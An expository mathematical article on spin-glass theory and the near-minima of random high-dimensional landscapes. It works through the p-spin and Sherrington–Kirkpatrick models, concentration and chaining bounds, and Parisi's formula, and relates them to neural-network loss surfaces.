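# Near-minima of random high-dimensional landscapes: spin-glass theory and neural network loss surfaces

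## Random landscapes, near-minima and training losses

A random landscape is a random function of very many variables. Physicists and mathematicians study the minima, saddles and low regions of such functions using spin-glass theory, named after the magnetic alloys it was first developed to describe. With it they can calculate the height of the lowest point, the number of other points nearly as low, and the distances between them. Random landscapes arise wherever a system has many parts and irregular interactions. Ros (2025), in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, mentions agents in an economy, species in an ecosystem and neurons in a network. A neural network's training loss is also a function of very many variables, and it has randomness because the data do, so it is natural to try the same calculations there, though it is harder to determine how well they carry over.

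The theory dates from 1975, when Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson modelled the alloys as magnets with random couplings between neighbouring atoms. In the same year, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick simplified the model by letting every atom interact with every other. They saw that their solution had to be wrong at low temperature because it gave a negative entropy, as Subag (2026) recounts in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*. Giorgio Parisi found the right formula in 1979, but his derivation was not a rigorous proof. Francesco Guerra proved in 2002 that the formula bounds the true value from one side, and within a year Michel Talagrand proved the bound from the other side. The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters (2024) highlighted Talagrand's proof when it gave him the Abel Prize.

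### Gaussian landscapes on a sphere

The parameters form a list x of d numbers. A Gaussian random function F assigns a random value F(x) to every x, and its values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its mean and covariance therefore determine its distribution. Here the mean is zero, so the covariance between the values at x and y is E[F(x)F(y)], the average of their product. It is large when a low value at x makes a low value at y likely.

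The points x lie on the unit sphere, so the squares of the d parameters add up to 1. Without some such constraint, a random cubic polynomial has no minimum. The overlap of two points x and y on the sphere is their inner product ⟨x,y⟩, which is 1 if the points coincide, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. The overlap determines the distance between the points, since ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2⟨x,y⟩. For example, an overlap of 0.5 means a distance of 1 and an angle of 60 degrees.

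Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always nearly orthogonal. Their overlap is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. In Ros's geometric description, whichever point is chosen as the pole, almost all of the sphere lies near the equator. An overlap of 0.5 between two low points of a landscape is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

A landscape is isotropic if its covariance depends on x and y only through their overlap:

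E[F(x)F(y)] = ξ(⟨x,y⟩).

Rotating such a landscape leaves its distribution unchanged. The theory's only input is the covariance function ξ. Isaac Schoenberg showed in 1942 that a function can be a valid covariance in every dimension only if it is a power series ξ(q) = ξ₀ + ξ₁q + ξ₂q² + … with no negative coefficients.

Each power in that series corresponds to a landscape that one can build by hand. For the third power, draw d³ independent standard Gaussian numbers G_ijk and set

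F(x) = Σ G_ijk x_i x_j x_k,

where i, j and k each run from 1 to d. To get the covariance, multiply F(x) by F(y) and average over the draw. Every term of the product contains two coefficients. Where they are different coefficients, they are independent with mean zero and the term averages to zero. Where they are the same one, its square averages to 1. What remains is

E[F(x)F(y)] = Σ (x_i y_i)(x_j y_j)(x_k y_k) = (Σ x_i y_i)³ = ⟨x,y⟩³.

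The same steps with p indices give ξ(q) = q^p. This is the pure p-spin model. Physicists call each variable a "spin".

For p = 3, the values at two points with overlap 0.5 have correlation 0.5³ = 0.125, which equals their covariance because the variance at each point is 1. The value at one point therefore accounts for only about 1.6% (0.125²) of the variance at the other. At overlap 0.9, the correlation is 0.729 for p = 3 but only about 0.35 for p = 10, so higher-degree landscapes vary over shorter distances and are rougher.

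Adding independent landscapes of different degrees gives a mixed model, such as ξ(q) = ½q² + ½q³, where an overlap of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.1875. By Schoenberg's result, every isotropic Gaussian landscape is a mixed model, possibly with a constant term added. Subag's γ₂ and γ₃ multiply the random polynomials themselves, so their squares appear in ξ.

### Energy, depth and stationary points

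The function to minimise is H(x) = √d·F(x), and its value at a point is the energy there. The factor √d makes the lowest energy proportional to d, just as the energy of a material is proportional to its number of atoms. The lowest energy scales this way because the sphere has room for about e^(cd) points with small mutual overlaps, for some constant c, and the values of F at these points are almost independent. The lowest of M independent standard Gaussian numbers is about −√(2 ln M), which here is −√(2cd), and multiplying by √d gives −d√(2c). This rough argument gives the right scale but not the right constant, which is harder to derive. When d is a million, the energy per parameter H/d is around 0.001 in size at a random point and of order 1 at the minimum.

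The lowest point is the ground state, and the depth of the landscape is −min H/d, a positive number. This depth hardly depends on the particular draw of the coefficients. Auffinger, Montanari and Subag (2022) recall in *Optimization of random high-dimensional functions* that the probability of a fixed deviation from the average shrinks exponentially with the dimension. We can therefore speak of the depth for a given ξ.

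A near-minimum is a point whose energy is within a small fraction ε of the lowest value, so that H(x) ≤ (1 − ε)·min H. If the lowest energy per parameter is −1.6 and ε is 0.01, every point with an energy per parameter of at most −1.584 qualifies. The definition restricts only the energy, so the gradient at a near-minimum may well be nonzero.

A stationary point is a point where the gradient along the sphere is zero. The Hessian there is the matrix of second derivatives along the d − 1 directions tangent to the sphere, and the index is the number of its negative eigenvalues, which is the number of independent downhill directions. A local minimum has index 0, and a saddle has both downhill and uphill directions.

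In the pure 2-spin landscape on the sphere, linear algebra shows that near-minima need not be local minima. The stationary points are the eigenvectors of a symmetric random matrix and their opposites, 2d points in total. The eigenvector with the k-th smallest eigenvalue has index k − 1, so the only local minima are the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue and its opposite, and both are ground states. For large d, the next few eigenvalues lie very close to the smallest one, so their eigenvectors are near-minima even though they are saddles.

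The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model is also of degree 2, and it is much harder. Its variables are spins s_i that can only be +1 or −1, and its energy, as Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) write it in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, is

H(s) = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j,

with one term for each pair i < j and independent Gaussian couplings J_ij of variance 1/d. Dividing s by √d puts it on the unit sphere, at one of the 2^d corners of a cube. The covariance of the energy at two corners with overlap q is d·q²/2, apart from a constant that does not grow with d. The SK model is thus the 2-spin landscape at half the variance, with only the corners allowed. The lowest eigenvector is practically never a corner, so the shortcut fails, and finding the depth took Parisi's formula.

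The ½ in that covariance often causes confusion. *Recipes for metastable states in Spin Glasses* (Franz and Parisi, 1995) also includes it in the spherical p-spin model, with covariance proportional to q^p/2. Many mathematicians leave it out, and many also maximise where physicists minimise, so published numbers need converting to a common convention before they can be compared.

| Published convention | Convention used here | Conversion |
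|---|---|---|
| Covariance d·q^p/2, as in *Recipes for metastable states in Spin Glasses* | Covariance d·q^p | Multiply energies by √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| Maximise H, as in Subag and Auffinger and colleagues | Minimise H | Flip the sign of the energy; a local maximum becomes a local minimum |
| Sphere of radius √d, overlap ⟨x,y⟩/d | Unit sphere, overlap ⟨x,y⟩ | Divide points by √d; energy per parameter stays the same |

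Energies published for the SK model itself normally include the ½.

### Why near-minima matter

A physical system at a positive temperature T occupies a configuration with probability proportional to exp(−H/T), where H is the configuration's energy. At low temperature, nearly all the probability falls on configurations slightly above the minimum energy, because they far outnumber those at the minimum. The measurable properties of the material are therefore averages over near-minima. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, describes this distribution, for large systems, as roughly uniform over all configurations beyond a certain energy level.

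In optimisation, near-minima matter because finding the exact minimum can take too much computing time. Checking all 2^d corners of a cube finds the SK ground state, but nobody can do this for d = 1,000. The practical aim is to get within a fraction ε of the minimum with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with d. Montanari (2024), in *Optimization of random cost functions and statistical physics*, points out that for some random landscapes ε probably cannot go to zero, because every point a polynomial-time algorithm finds stays above the ground state by an energy proportional to d. For those landscapes, the points of interest are the lowest ones such an algorithm can find, and their energy is compared with that of the ground state.

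Statisticians encounter near-minima because they estimate parameters by minimising a function of noisy data. Suppose a network of friendships contains two hidden communities of equal size, with ties more common inside a community than across. The most likely division is the one that cuts the fewest ties, so it is the ground state of a random landscape very like the SK model. But the statistician cares about its overlap with the true division (here, the share of people in the right group minus the share in the wrong one). A division that cuts a few more ties might have a higher or lower overlap, and the number of cut ties alone does not determine which.

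This difficulty is greater in machine learning. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, describe the training loss of a large network as having many near-optima that perform differently on new data, and say that the training algorithm in effect determines which one is reached. If so, a theory of the global minimum alone would miss most of what practitioners want to know.

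### A training loss as a random function

Now let x stand for the weights of a neural network, and let the training data be n pairs, each made of an input a_i and a correct answer y_i. The network computes a prediction f(a_i; x). Its error on the i-th pair is

F_i(x) = y_i − f(a_i; x),

and under the common squared loss, training means minimising

H(x) = ½ Σ F_i(x)².

*Solving systems of Random Equations via First and Second-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Montanari and Subag, 2023) sets the problem up this way. The randomness comes from the data. Each data point is a random draw from some population, so F_i(x) is a random number for fixed weights x and a random function as the weights vary. If two teams train the same architecture on different samples of a thousand images from one collection, they descend different landscapes drawn from the same distribution.

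*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) follows earlier work in treating the network's output as a random function of its weights, again with random input data, and counts the stationary points of that function. Working with the errors instead has the advantage that training directly reduces the sum of their squares.

The errors of a real network are not Gaussian. Montanari and Urbani replace them with Gaussian functions that have the same mean and covariance, and report that the resulting theory describes actual two-layer networks well. Even after this replacement, the loss differs from the simplest spin glass in two ways. It is a sum of squares, so it cannot go below zero and may reach zero exactly, and its covariance is not isotropic. Exchanging two hidden neurons, for instance, leaves every prediction unchanged, even when the old and new weight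 vectors are far apart.

For a sum of squares, the natural scale for the energy is u = H/n, the energy per data point or, equivalently, per equation F_i(x) = 0. The ratio α = n/d is the number of data points per parameter. If each F_i has mean zero and variance 1, then u is about ½ at randomly chosen weights, and its minimum lies between 0 and ½. Because the minimum can be zero, the tolerance can't be defined as a fraction of it. Montanari and Subag therefore call x a near-solution if the sum of the F_i(x)² is at most nε, which is the same as u ≤ ε/2.

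### The order of the questions

The study of a landscape naturally starts with its depth. If an optimiser stops at an energy per parameter of −1.6, the result is nearly perfect if the depth is 1.61 and poor if it is 2, and we can't tell which from the optimiser's output alone. The next step is to find how many near-minima there are, how far apart they lie, and how many minima and saddles there are at each height, since a landscape with two minima and one with exponentially many can have the same depth. Only then does it make sense to ask which energies an algorithm can reach in a reasonable time. Ros studies random landscapes in much the same order, from the global minimum through the structure above it to the dynamics of optimisation.

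It is also unclear whether a neural network's loss resembles the model closely enough for any of these answers to apply. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that the early and influential comparisons with spin glasses assumed independent variables and redundant parameters, and that nobody has verified either assumption for the architectures used in practice.

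## Calculating the depth of the minimum

The more precise methods for calculating the depth −min H/d apply to fewer landscapes. For any Gaussian landscape, a concentration inequality limits how much the depth can change from one draw to the next, and the majorizing measure theorem gives its order of magnitude. For an isotropic landscape, a short comparison argument gives an upper bound with an explicit constant, and Parisi's formula gives the exact value in the limit of large d.

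### How much the depth varies between draws

If a function of independent standard Gaussian variables never changes by more than δ when its input vector moves a Euclidean distance δ, then its value differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−t²/2). Guédon and Prochno (2024) point out in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* that this bound does not depend on the number of inputs.

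The minimum of the pure 3-spin landscape is such a function. Its inputs are the d³ coefficients G_ijk. On the unit sphere the squares of the products x_i x_j x_k that multiply them add up to 1, so moving the coefficients by δ changes F(x) by at most δ at every x. The lowest value then also changes by at most δ. Since the depth is −min F/√d,

P(|depth − average depth| > s) ≤ 2·exp(−d s²/2).

For a general Gaussian landscape, the Borell–TIS inequality gives the exponent −d s²/(2σ²), where σ² is the largest variance of F at any point. TIS stands for Tsirelson, Ibragimov and Sudakov.

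With σ = 1 and d = 1,000, a deviation of 0.1 has probability at most about 1.3%. With d = 10,000, a deviation of 0.05 has probability below one in 100,000. The inequality gives no information about much smaller deviations, since for d = 1,000 and a deviation of 0.02 the bound is above 1.

The true variation is often smaller. Chen and Sen (2015), in *Parisi formula, disorder chaos and fluctuation for the ground state energy*, proved that the variance of min H grows more slowly than d on the sphere when all the degrees are even. They also cite a result of Eliran Subag and Ofer Zeitouni that min H varies by an amount of order 1 in pure models of degree 7 or more, so the depth varies by about 1/d.

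The remaining step is to find the average. It converges to a limit as d grows, but this was hard to prove, and Guerra and Fabio Toninelli did so for the SK model only in 2002.

### The majorizing measure theorem

The average depth depends on how many nearly independent values the landscape takes. To count them, we need a distance that is small when two points almost always have similar values. The covariance supplies one:

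ρ(x, y) = √E[(F(x) − F(y))²].

For an isotropic landscape, ρ² = 2ξ(1) − 2ξ(⟨x,y⟩). In the pure 3-spin model, the distance ρ is 1.41 between orthogonal points, 1.32 between points with overlap 0.5, and 0.74 between points with overlap 0.9.

Let N(ε) be the smallest number of balls of ρ-radius ε that cover the whole parameter set. Two classical bounds use only this function. Sudakov's inequality is a lower bound: the average of max F is at least a constant times ε√log₂N(ε), for whichever ε we like. Dudley's is an upper bound, a constant times the integral of √log₂N(ε) over all ε. Guédon and Prochno describe the gap between them geometrically. If we plot √log₂N(ε) against ε, Dudley's bound is the area under the curve and Sudakov's is the largest rectangle that fits under it. (Maxima and minima are interchangeable here because −F has the same distribution as F.)

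On the sphere, N(ε) is exponential in d, so the height of the curve is proportional to √d, as are the area under it and the area of the rectangle. This confirms that max F is of order √d and the depth is of order 1. For other sets, such as some ellipsoids, Dudley's bound is too large by more than a constant factor, because covering numbers alone aren't enough to determine the order of max F.

Chaining is the technique that repairs this. It approximates each point x by a sequence of coarser points and controls the landscape one step at a time:

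1. Choose finite sets of points T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. T₀ is a single point x₀, and T_k has at most 2^(2^k) points, so the limits are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on.
2. For each x, let π_k(x) be the point of T_k nearest to x in the distance ρ. Walk from x₀ to π₁(x), then to π₂(x), and on towards x. The difference F(x) − F(x₀) is the sum of the changes along the walk.
3. Each change is Gaussian with standard deviation ρ(π_k(x), π_{k−1}(x)). It exceeds u·2^(k/2) standard deviations with probability at most exp(−u²·2^(k−1)).
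4. Many points x share the same early steps, so there are at most 2^(2^(k+1)) different steps at level k. With u = 4, the chance that any first-level step exceeds its limit is at most 16·e⁻¹⁶, about two in a million. At higher levels the chance is far smaller still.

Except with that tiny probability, every x satisfies all the limits, and adding them up bounds F(x) − F(x₀) for all x simultaneously. A direct union bound over all x would fail because it would count neighbouring points as separate chances to find a high value, even though their values are almost identical.

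The total for the worst x, with the sets chosen as well as possible, is the functional γ₂:

γ₂ = inf over (T_k) of sup over x of Σ_k 2^(k/2)·ρ(x, T_k),

where ρ(x, T_k) is the distance from x to the nearest point of T_k. Dudley's bound amounts to taking the worst x separately at each level and then adding. In γ₂ a single x has to be bad at all levels, which is why it can be much smaller.

The majorizing measure theorem is that γ₂ has the right size in both directions. There are universal constants c and C such that, for every Gaussian random function with mean zero,

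c·γ₂ ≤ E[max F] ≤ C·γ₂.

Xavier Fernique proved an upper bound of this kind in 1975 and conjectured that it was sharp, as *Majorizing Measures for the Optimizer* (2020) recounts. Talagrand proved the lower bound in 1985. The term "majorizing measure" comes from Fernique's version, which used probability measures on the parameter set instead of finite sets of points.

Dividing by √d gives the depth, but only up to a constant factor. The chaining argument above, with u = 4, gives a factor of about 11 in the upper bound. More careful work lowers this factor, but the theorem is not meant to distinguish a depth of 1.61 from a depth of 2. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) stresses that the theorem guarantees good sets T_k without explaining how to find them. Evenly spread points work on a sphere with an isotropic covariance, but with a complicated covariance, finding good sets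 can be most of the work.

The theorem is most useful when nothing sharper applies, such as for finding how the depth scales with d when the covariance has no symmetry. Its upper bound, which comes from chaining, also holds for non-Gaussian functions whose increments have Gaussian-like tails. *A remark on the majorizing measures theorem for general processes* (2026) proves the lower bound for random vectors where the divergence between the distribution and a shifted copy of it grows at most quadratically with the size of the shift.

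### A comparison bound for isotropic landscapes

With an isotropic covariance, we can get an explicit constant in a few lines using a comparison principle due to David Slepian and generalised by Fernique. The principle is that if the distances ρ of one Gaussian function are never larger than those of another, the first function's expected maximum is no larger than the second's.

For the second function, take a random linear one, Y(x) = √ξ′(1)·⟨g, x⟩, where g is a list of d independent standard Gaussians. Write q for the overlap of x and y. Then

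E[(F(x) − F(y))²] = 2(ξ(1) − ξ(q)), and E[(Y(x) − Y(y))²] = 2ξ′(1)(1 − q).

The first is at most the second because ξ has no negative coefficients, so its slope between q and 1 never exceeds ξ′(1). The maximum of Y on the unit sphere is √ξ′(1) times the length of g, which averages at most √d. Therefore

average depth ≤ √ξ′(1)

in every dimension. For the pure 3-spin model, the bound is √3 ≈ 1.732.

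Chen and Sen proved that on the sphere the bound is exact in the limit of large d if and only if ξ′(1) ≥ ξ″(1). The pure 2-spin model satisfies this condition with equality (both sides are 2), and its depth is √2, which agrees with the lowest eigenvalue of the random matrix. Pure models of degree p ≥ 3 violate it, since ξ′(1) = p and ξ″(1) = p(p − 1).

A strong enough random linear term makes the comparison bound exact. For ξ(q) = bq + q³, this requires b + 3 ≥ 6. The bound is too high at b = 0, but at b = 3 it gives the exact depth, √6 ≈ 2.449.

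### Parisi's formula at zero temperature

Parisi's formula closes the gap. On the sphere, in the form that Chen and Sen proved, it reads

depth = min ½ [ ξ′(1)·L − ∫₀¹ ξ″(q)·A(q) dq + ∫₀¹ dq/(L − A(q)) ],

where A(q) is the integral of α from 0 to q. The minimum runs over numbers L and functions α on the interval from 0 to 1, where α is non-negative and never decreases, and L is larger than A(1). It is the limiting depth as d goes to infinity, and a unique pair (L, α) attains it.

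The function α is the order parameter, and it describes the overlaps between near-minima. At positive temperature T, Parisi's formula is a minimum over distribution functions x_T on the interval from 0 to 1. Under suitable hypotheses, the minimising x_T(q) is the probability that two points have overlap at most q when they are drawn independently on the same landscape with probability proportional to exp(−H/T). As T goes to 0, x_T(q)/T tends to α(q). Thus at a low temperature, two random near-minima have overlap at most q with probability about T·α(q).

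If α is zero everywhere, nearly all pairs of near-minima are close together, in a single group. If α is a positive constant, some pairs are orthogonal and the rest nearly coincide, with no pairs in between. If α increases continuously, pairs occur at a whole range of overlaps. The next section describes how near-minima form groups. Calculating the depth doesn't require guessing α, because the minimization in the formula determines it.

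Setting α = 0 in the formula gives ½(ξ′(1)·L + 1/L), which has its minimum value, √ξ′(1), at L = 1/√ξ′(1). The comparison bound is therefore Parisi's formula with the order parameter set to zero.

Chen and Sen also solved a case where α is continuous. If ξ′(1) < ξ″(1) and the function 1/√ξ″ is concave, the depth is the integral of √ξ″(q) from 0 to 1. For ξ(q) = q² + q⁴/12, this is the integral of √(2 + q²), which is 1.5245. The comparison bound is 1.5275, about 0.2% higher.

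### The pure 3-spin model in full

For ξ(q) = q³, the optimal α turns out to be a constant, a. Then A(q) = aq, and with ξ′(1) = 3 and ξ″(q) = 6q the integrals are elementary. The middle one is 2a, the last is (1/a)·log(L/(L − a)), and the formula becomes

depth = ½ · min over L > a > 0 of [ 3L − 2a + (1/a)·log(L/(L − a)) ].

Setting the derivative in L to zero gives L(L − a) = 1/3. Setting the derivative in a to zero and substituting the first equation gives log(3L²) = 3La − 2a². Now let w = 3L². The first equation turns both La and a² into functions of w, and a single equation remains:

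log w = (w − 1) − 2(w − 1)²/(3w).

One solution is w = 1, which means a = 0 and gives back the bound √3. The other is w ≈ 2.817, so that L ≈ 0.969 and a ≈ 0.625. At this point the bracket simplifies to 2(3L − 2a), and the depth is

3 × 0.9690 − 2 × 0.6250 ≈ 1.657.

If we fix a and minimise over L alone, we can see how much the choice of a matters:

| a | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.732 |
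| 0.25 | 1.683 |
| 0.5 | 1.660 |
| 0.625 | 1.657 |
| 0.75 | 1.660 |
| 1 | 1.679 |

The curve is flat near its lowest point, so a rough value of *a* gives the depth to within a few thousandths. Finding *a* accurately takes more care.

This calculation assumed that α is constant, and a more complicated α might have given a lower value. Chen and Sen provide a test that settles the matter. Define

m(s) = ξ′(s) − ∫₀ˢ dq/(L − A(q))²,

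and let g(u) be the integral of m from u to 1. A pair (L, α) is optimal exactly when m(1) = 0, g is nowhere negative, and α increases only at points where g = 0. Here m(s) = 3s² − s/(L(L − as)). It vanishes at s = 1, by the first equation for L and a. It is positive between about 0.55 and 1 and negative between 0 and 0.55. So as u moves down from 1, g rises from zero until u ≈ 0.55 and then falls, and the second equation for L and a makes it return to exactly zero at u = 0. Since the only increase of α is its jump from 0 to a at q = 0, the pair passes.

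The two numbers also determine how much two points drawn at random overlap at a low temperature T. The points are nearly orthogonal with probability about 0.625·T, and otherwise their overlap is about 1 − (L − a)·T, or 1 − 0.344·T. At T = 0.1, about 6% of pairs are nearly orthogonal and the others have overlap near 0.97.

Chen and Sen solve every pure model of degree 3 or more in the same way, but their normalisation is ξ(q) = q^p/p. For p = 3 their expression gives 0.957, and we have to multiply by √3 to get 1.657. Forgetting this factor is an easy mistake, and the result does not look obviously wrong. Converted to ξ(q) = q^p, the depths are:

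| Degree p | Comparison bound √p | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1.732 | 1.657 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 1.794 |
| 10 | 3.162 | 2.135 |

The bound is 4.5% too high for p = 3 and 48% too high for p = 10. It depends only on the slope of ξ at 1, which is steep for a rough landscape of high degree even though the minimum is not correspondingly deep.

### Why the formula is correct

The proofs work at positive temperature and take the limit T → 0 at the end. They are easiest to describe for the SK model, where x is one of the 2^d corners of the cube. With β = 1/T, the free energy per parameter is

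φ(β) = (1/d)·E[log Σ exp(−βH(x))],

where the sum runs over all corners. For large β the lowest corners dominate the sum, and φ(β)/β exceeds the average depth by at most (log 2)/β. At β = 1,000 that is less than 0.001.

In *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model*, Guerra interpolates between the true energy and a simpler one. The true energy is hard to analyse because it couples every pair of spins. In the simpler energy, each spin interacts only with its own random field, so the sum over corners factorises. A parameter t runs from 0 to 1, giving the pair couplings weight √t and the single-spin fields weight √(1 − t).

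Guerra built the fields in layers, one for each step of a trial order parameter. This order parameter is a step function that takes increasing values m₁, m₂, … and jumps at the overlaps q₁, q₂, and so on. The layers are averaged out one after another, each with its own m as an exponent. At t = 0, this nested average can be computed exactly and, after a simple correction, equals Parisi's functional at the trial order parameter. At t = 1, only the true free energy is left.

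The derivative in t then determines how the two ends differ. Integration by parts over the Gaussian couplings gives an exact identity:

trial value − true value = (β²/4) · Σ_a (m_{a+1} − m_a) · (average of (R − q_a)²).

Here R is the overlap of two copies of the system in the same landscape, and the average is over t and over a distribution that depends on the layer a. Every term is non-negative because the values m_a increase with a, so any trial order parameter gives an upper bound on the free energy, and hence on the depth, for every d.

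To prove equality, Talagrand had to show that the bound is tight for the best trial order parameter. *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (Chatterjee, 2026) sketches his 2006 proof. Talagrand considered several copies of the system in the same landscape and constrained their overlaps to narrow windows around the prescribed values q_a. Comparing a system of d spins with one of d − 1 spins reproduces Parisi's nested averages step by step, and a further interpolation controls the errors. The hardest part was showing that the constraint does not lower the free energy at leading order in d, which Talagrand did using the sharp inequalities developed in the preceding years.

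Both proofs need an even ξ. For a general ξ, the square (R − q)² in Guerra's identity becomes, up to a constant factor, ξ(R) − ξ(q) − (R − q)ξ′(q). In the 3-spin model, where ξ(q) = q³, this equals (R − q)²(R + 2q), which is negative when R < −2q. The sign argument then fails unless one can rule out such negative overlaps.

Dmitry Panchenko later proved the formula on the cube for all mixed models, including those of odd degree, and Wei-Kuo Chen did the same on the sphere. The value 1.657 for p = 3 depends on Chen's theorem. The zero-temperature versions came afterwards because it was not obvious that a minimum over order parameters would stay meaningful as T → 0. *Parisi formula for the ground state energy in the mixed p-spin model* (Auffinger and Chen, 2016) takes the limit on the cube. Chen and Sen took it on the sphere, where Aukosh Jagannath and Ian Tobasco also derived a formula.

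### The SK model and the error of assuming one group

On the cube, the terms with L are replaced by a differential equation. For the SK model, with the usual ½ in its covariance, the formula is

depth = min over α of [ f(0, 0) − ½·∫₀¹ q·α(q) dq ],

where f(q, y) solves ∂f/∂q + ½(∂²f/∂y² + α(q)·(∂f/∂y)²) = 0 backwards from f(1, y) = |y|. There is no closed-form solution, but the minimum can be computed numerically, and Montanari quotes 0.763168 ± 0.000002.

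With α = 0 the equation describes the diffusion of heat, and f(0, 0) is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick obtained this value using the replica trick. Writing Z for the sum of exp(−βH) over all corners, the trick obtains the average of log Z from the averages of Zⁿ for whole numbers n by extrapolating to n = 0. The average of Zⁿ involves n copies of the system in the same landscape, and they assumed that every pair of copies has the same overlap, as it would if all the near-minima formed one group.

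The negative entropy was one sign that this assumption fails, since a system with finitely many states cannot have negative entropy. Early simulations were another, pointing to 0.75 ± 0.01 according to Stojnic (2025) in *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK-model ground state free energy*. Parisi's scheme with two steps of replica symmetry breaking, in which α is a step function, lowers the prediction to 0.7636. No finite number of steps is exactly right for SK. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (2026) shows that the order parameter comes to increase over the whole interval from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls to zero.

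| Method for the SK depth | Result |
|---|---|
| Union bound over all 2^d corners | at most 0.833 |
| One group (α = 0), or comparison with a linear function | at most 0.798 |
| Two steps of replica symmetry breaking | 0.7636 |
| Full Parisi formula | 0.763168 |

The first row, √(log 2), comes from treating the energies of the 2^d corners as independent. The formula is a minimum over α, and assuming too simple a structure restricts α, which can only raise the result. The error in every row is therefore an overestimate of the depth.

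Mourrat (2025), in *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula*, counts this minimum among the formula's surprises, since statistical mechanics normally expresses a free energy as a maximum over states, in which energy competes with entropy. He also describes a newer version that is a maximum, which makes it possible to bound the depth from below by hand. At zero temperature, the maximum is over random processes M_t that are fair games, with |M₁| ≤ 1, and that satisfy

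∫_t¹ (E[M_s²] − s) ds ≥ 0 for every t between 0 and 1.

For SK, we maximise E[M₁B₁], where B is a Brownian motion. Setting M₁ to the sign of B₁ would give 0.798 but violate the constraint. Using the sign of B at the earlier time π/4 instead satisfies the constraint and gives √½ ≈ 0.707. The SK depth therefore lies between 0.707 and 0.798, and deriving these bounds requires no numerical work.

An overstated depth makes an optimiser look worse than it is. For example, an optimiser that stops at an energy per parameter of −1.63 on the pure 3-spin landscape is 1.6% short of the true depth of 1.657, but it appears 5.9% short when measured against the single-group value of 1.732.

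## Finding how many near-minima there are and how far apart

If two near-minima are drawn at a low temperature T, the probability that their overlap is at most q is about T·α(q), where α is the order parameter from Parisi's formula. Two landscapes from the last section show how different the arrangements of near-minima can be.

In the pure 3-spin model, where α is the constant 0.625, about 6% of pairs are nearly orthogonal at T = 0.1 and the rest nearly coincide. The near-minima therefore form small groups that are nearly orthogonal to one another. Physicists call this one-step replica symmetry breaking because α jumps once.

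For ξ(q) = q² + q⁴/12, α increases continuously. In Chen and Sen's solution, L − A(q) equals 1/√ξ″(q), and differentiating this gives

α(q) = q/(2 + q²)^(3/2).

At T = 0.1, the probability of an overlap of at most 0.25 is 0.8%. It rises to 1.5% for 0.5 and 1.8% for 0.75, and the remaining 98% of pairs lie above that, mostly near 0.94. Most pairs are again close together, but now every intermediate overlap occurs too. This is full replica symmetry breaking, and the SK model has it as well. (The SK landscape and the one with ξ(q) = q² + q⁴/12 contain only even degrees, so H(x) = H(−x), and "overlap" there means its absolute value. In the 3-spin model H(−x) = −H(x), so the opposite of a near-minimum is a near-maximum.)

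Subag gives a condition under which the link between α and overlaps is rigorous. The sum of 1/p over the degrees p in the mixture ξ must diverge for the even degrees and the odd degrees separately. No pure model satisfies this condition, but we can add a small term of every degree to any landscape so that it does, and this changes the depth as little as we like.

### Separate groups in the pure p-spin model

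Subag and Zeitouni proved that, in every pure model with p ≥ 3, the energies of the lowest minima form a Poisson process. They fall at random along the energy axis, with a density that grows exponentially with energy. For p = 3 the growth rate is again 0.625 per unit of energy, so the gap between the lowest minimum and the next averages 1/0.625 = 1.6 in any large dimension. With a million parameters, the ground state has an energy of about −1,657,000, and the next minimum is typically one or two units higher.

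At temperature T, the neighbourhood of a minimum with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/T). For Poisson energies with growth rate a, the probability that two independent draws land near different minima is exactly aT, provided aT is below 1. Here aT is 0.0625, which explains the 6%.

For pure models at low temperature and large d, Subag proved that almost all of the probability lies on thin bands around the lowest few minima, rather than at the minima themselves. Each band consists of points at nearly the same overlap with its minimum. For p = 3 and T = 0.1, that overlap is about 0.983, which corresponds to a distance of 0.19. Points closer to the minimum have lower energy, but there are exponentially fewer of them. Two points from the same band have overlap 0.983² ≈ 0.97, because they are displaced from the minimum in perpendicular directions.

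Talagrand proved a similar result on the cube in 2000. As Gamarnik, Jagannath and Kızıldağ (2023) summarise it in *Shattering in the Ising Pure p-Spin Model*, for large enough p, at any temperature, the low region splits into lumps that together carry almost all the probability. The overlap between two points is near 1 if they are in the same lump and near 0 if they are in different lumps. Talagrand also showed that replica symmetry breaking begins at an inverse temperature between (1 − 2^(−p))·√(2 log 2) and √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.177. The depth therefore lies between the same two numbers, so for p = 10 it is between 1.176 and 1.177.

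### Counting pairs, and the overlap gap

Counting pairs of corners shows where the lumps come from. There are about exp(d·[log 2 + h]) pairs with overlap q, where h is the entropy −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r) at r = (1 + q)/2. If two energies have correlation q^p, the probability that both are below −E·d is at most exp(−d·E²/(1 + q^p)). The expected number of such pairs is therefore at most exp(d·s), with

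s = log 2 + h − E²/(1 + q^p).

Where s is negative, the landscape almost certainly has no such pair. For p = 10, the values are:

| Overlap q | s for energies at 90% of the maximum depth | s for energies at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.263 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 0.077 | −0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | −0.112 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | −0.036 |
| 0.95 | 0.108 | 0.028 |

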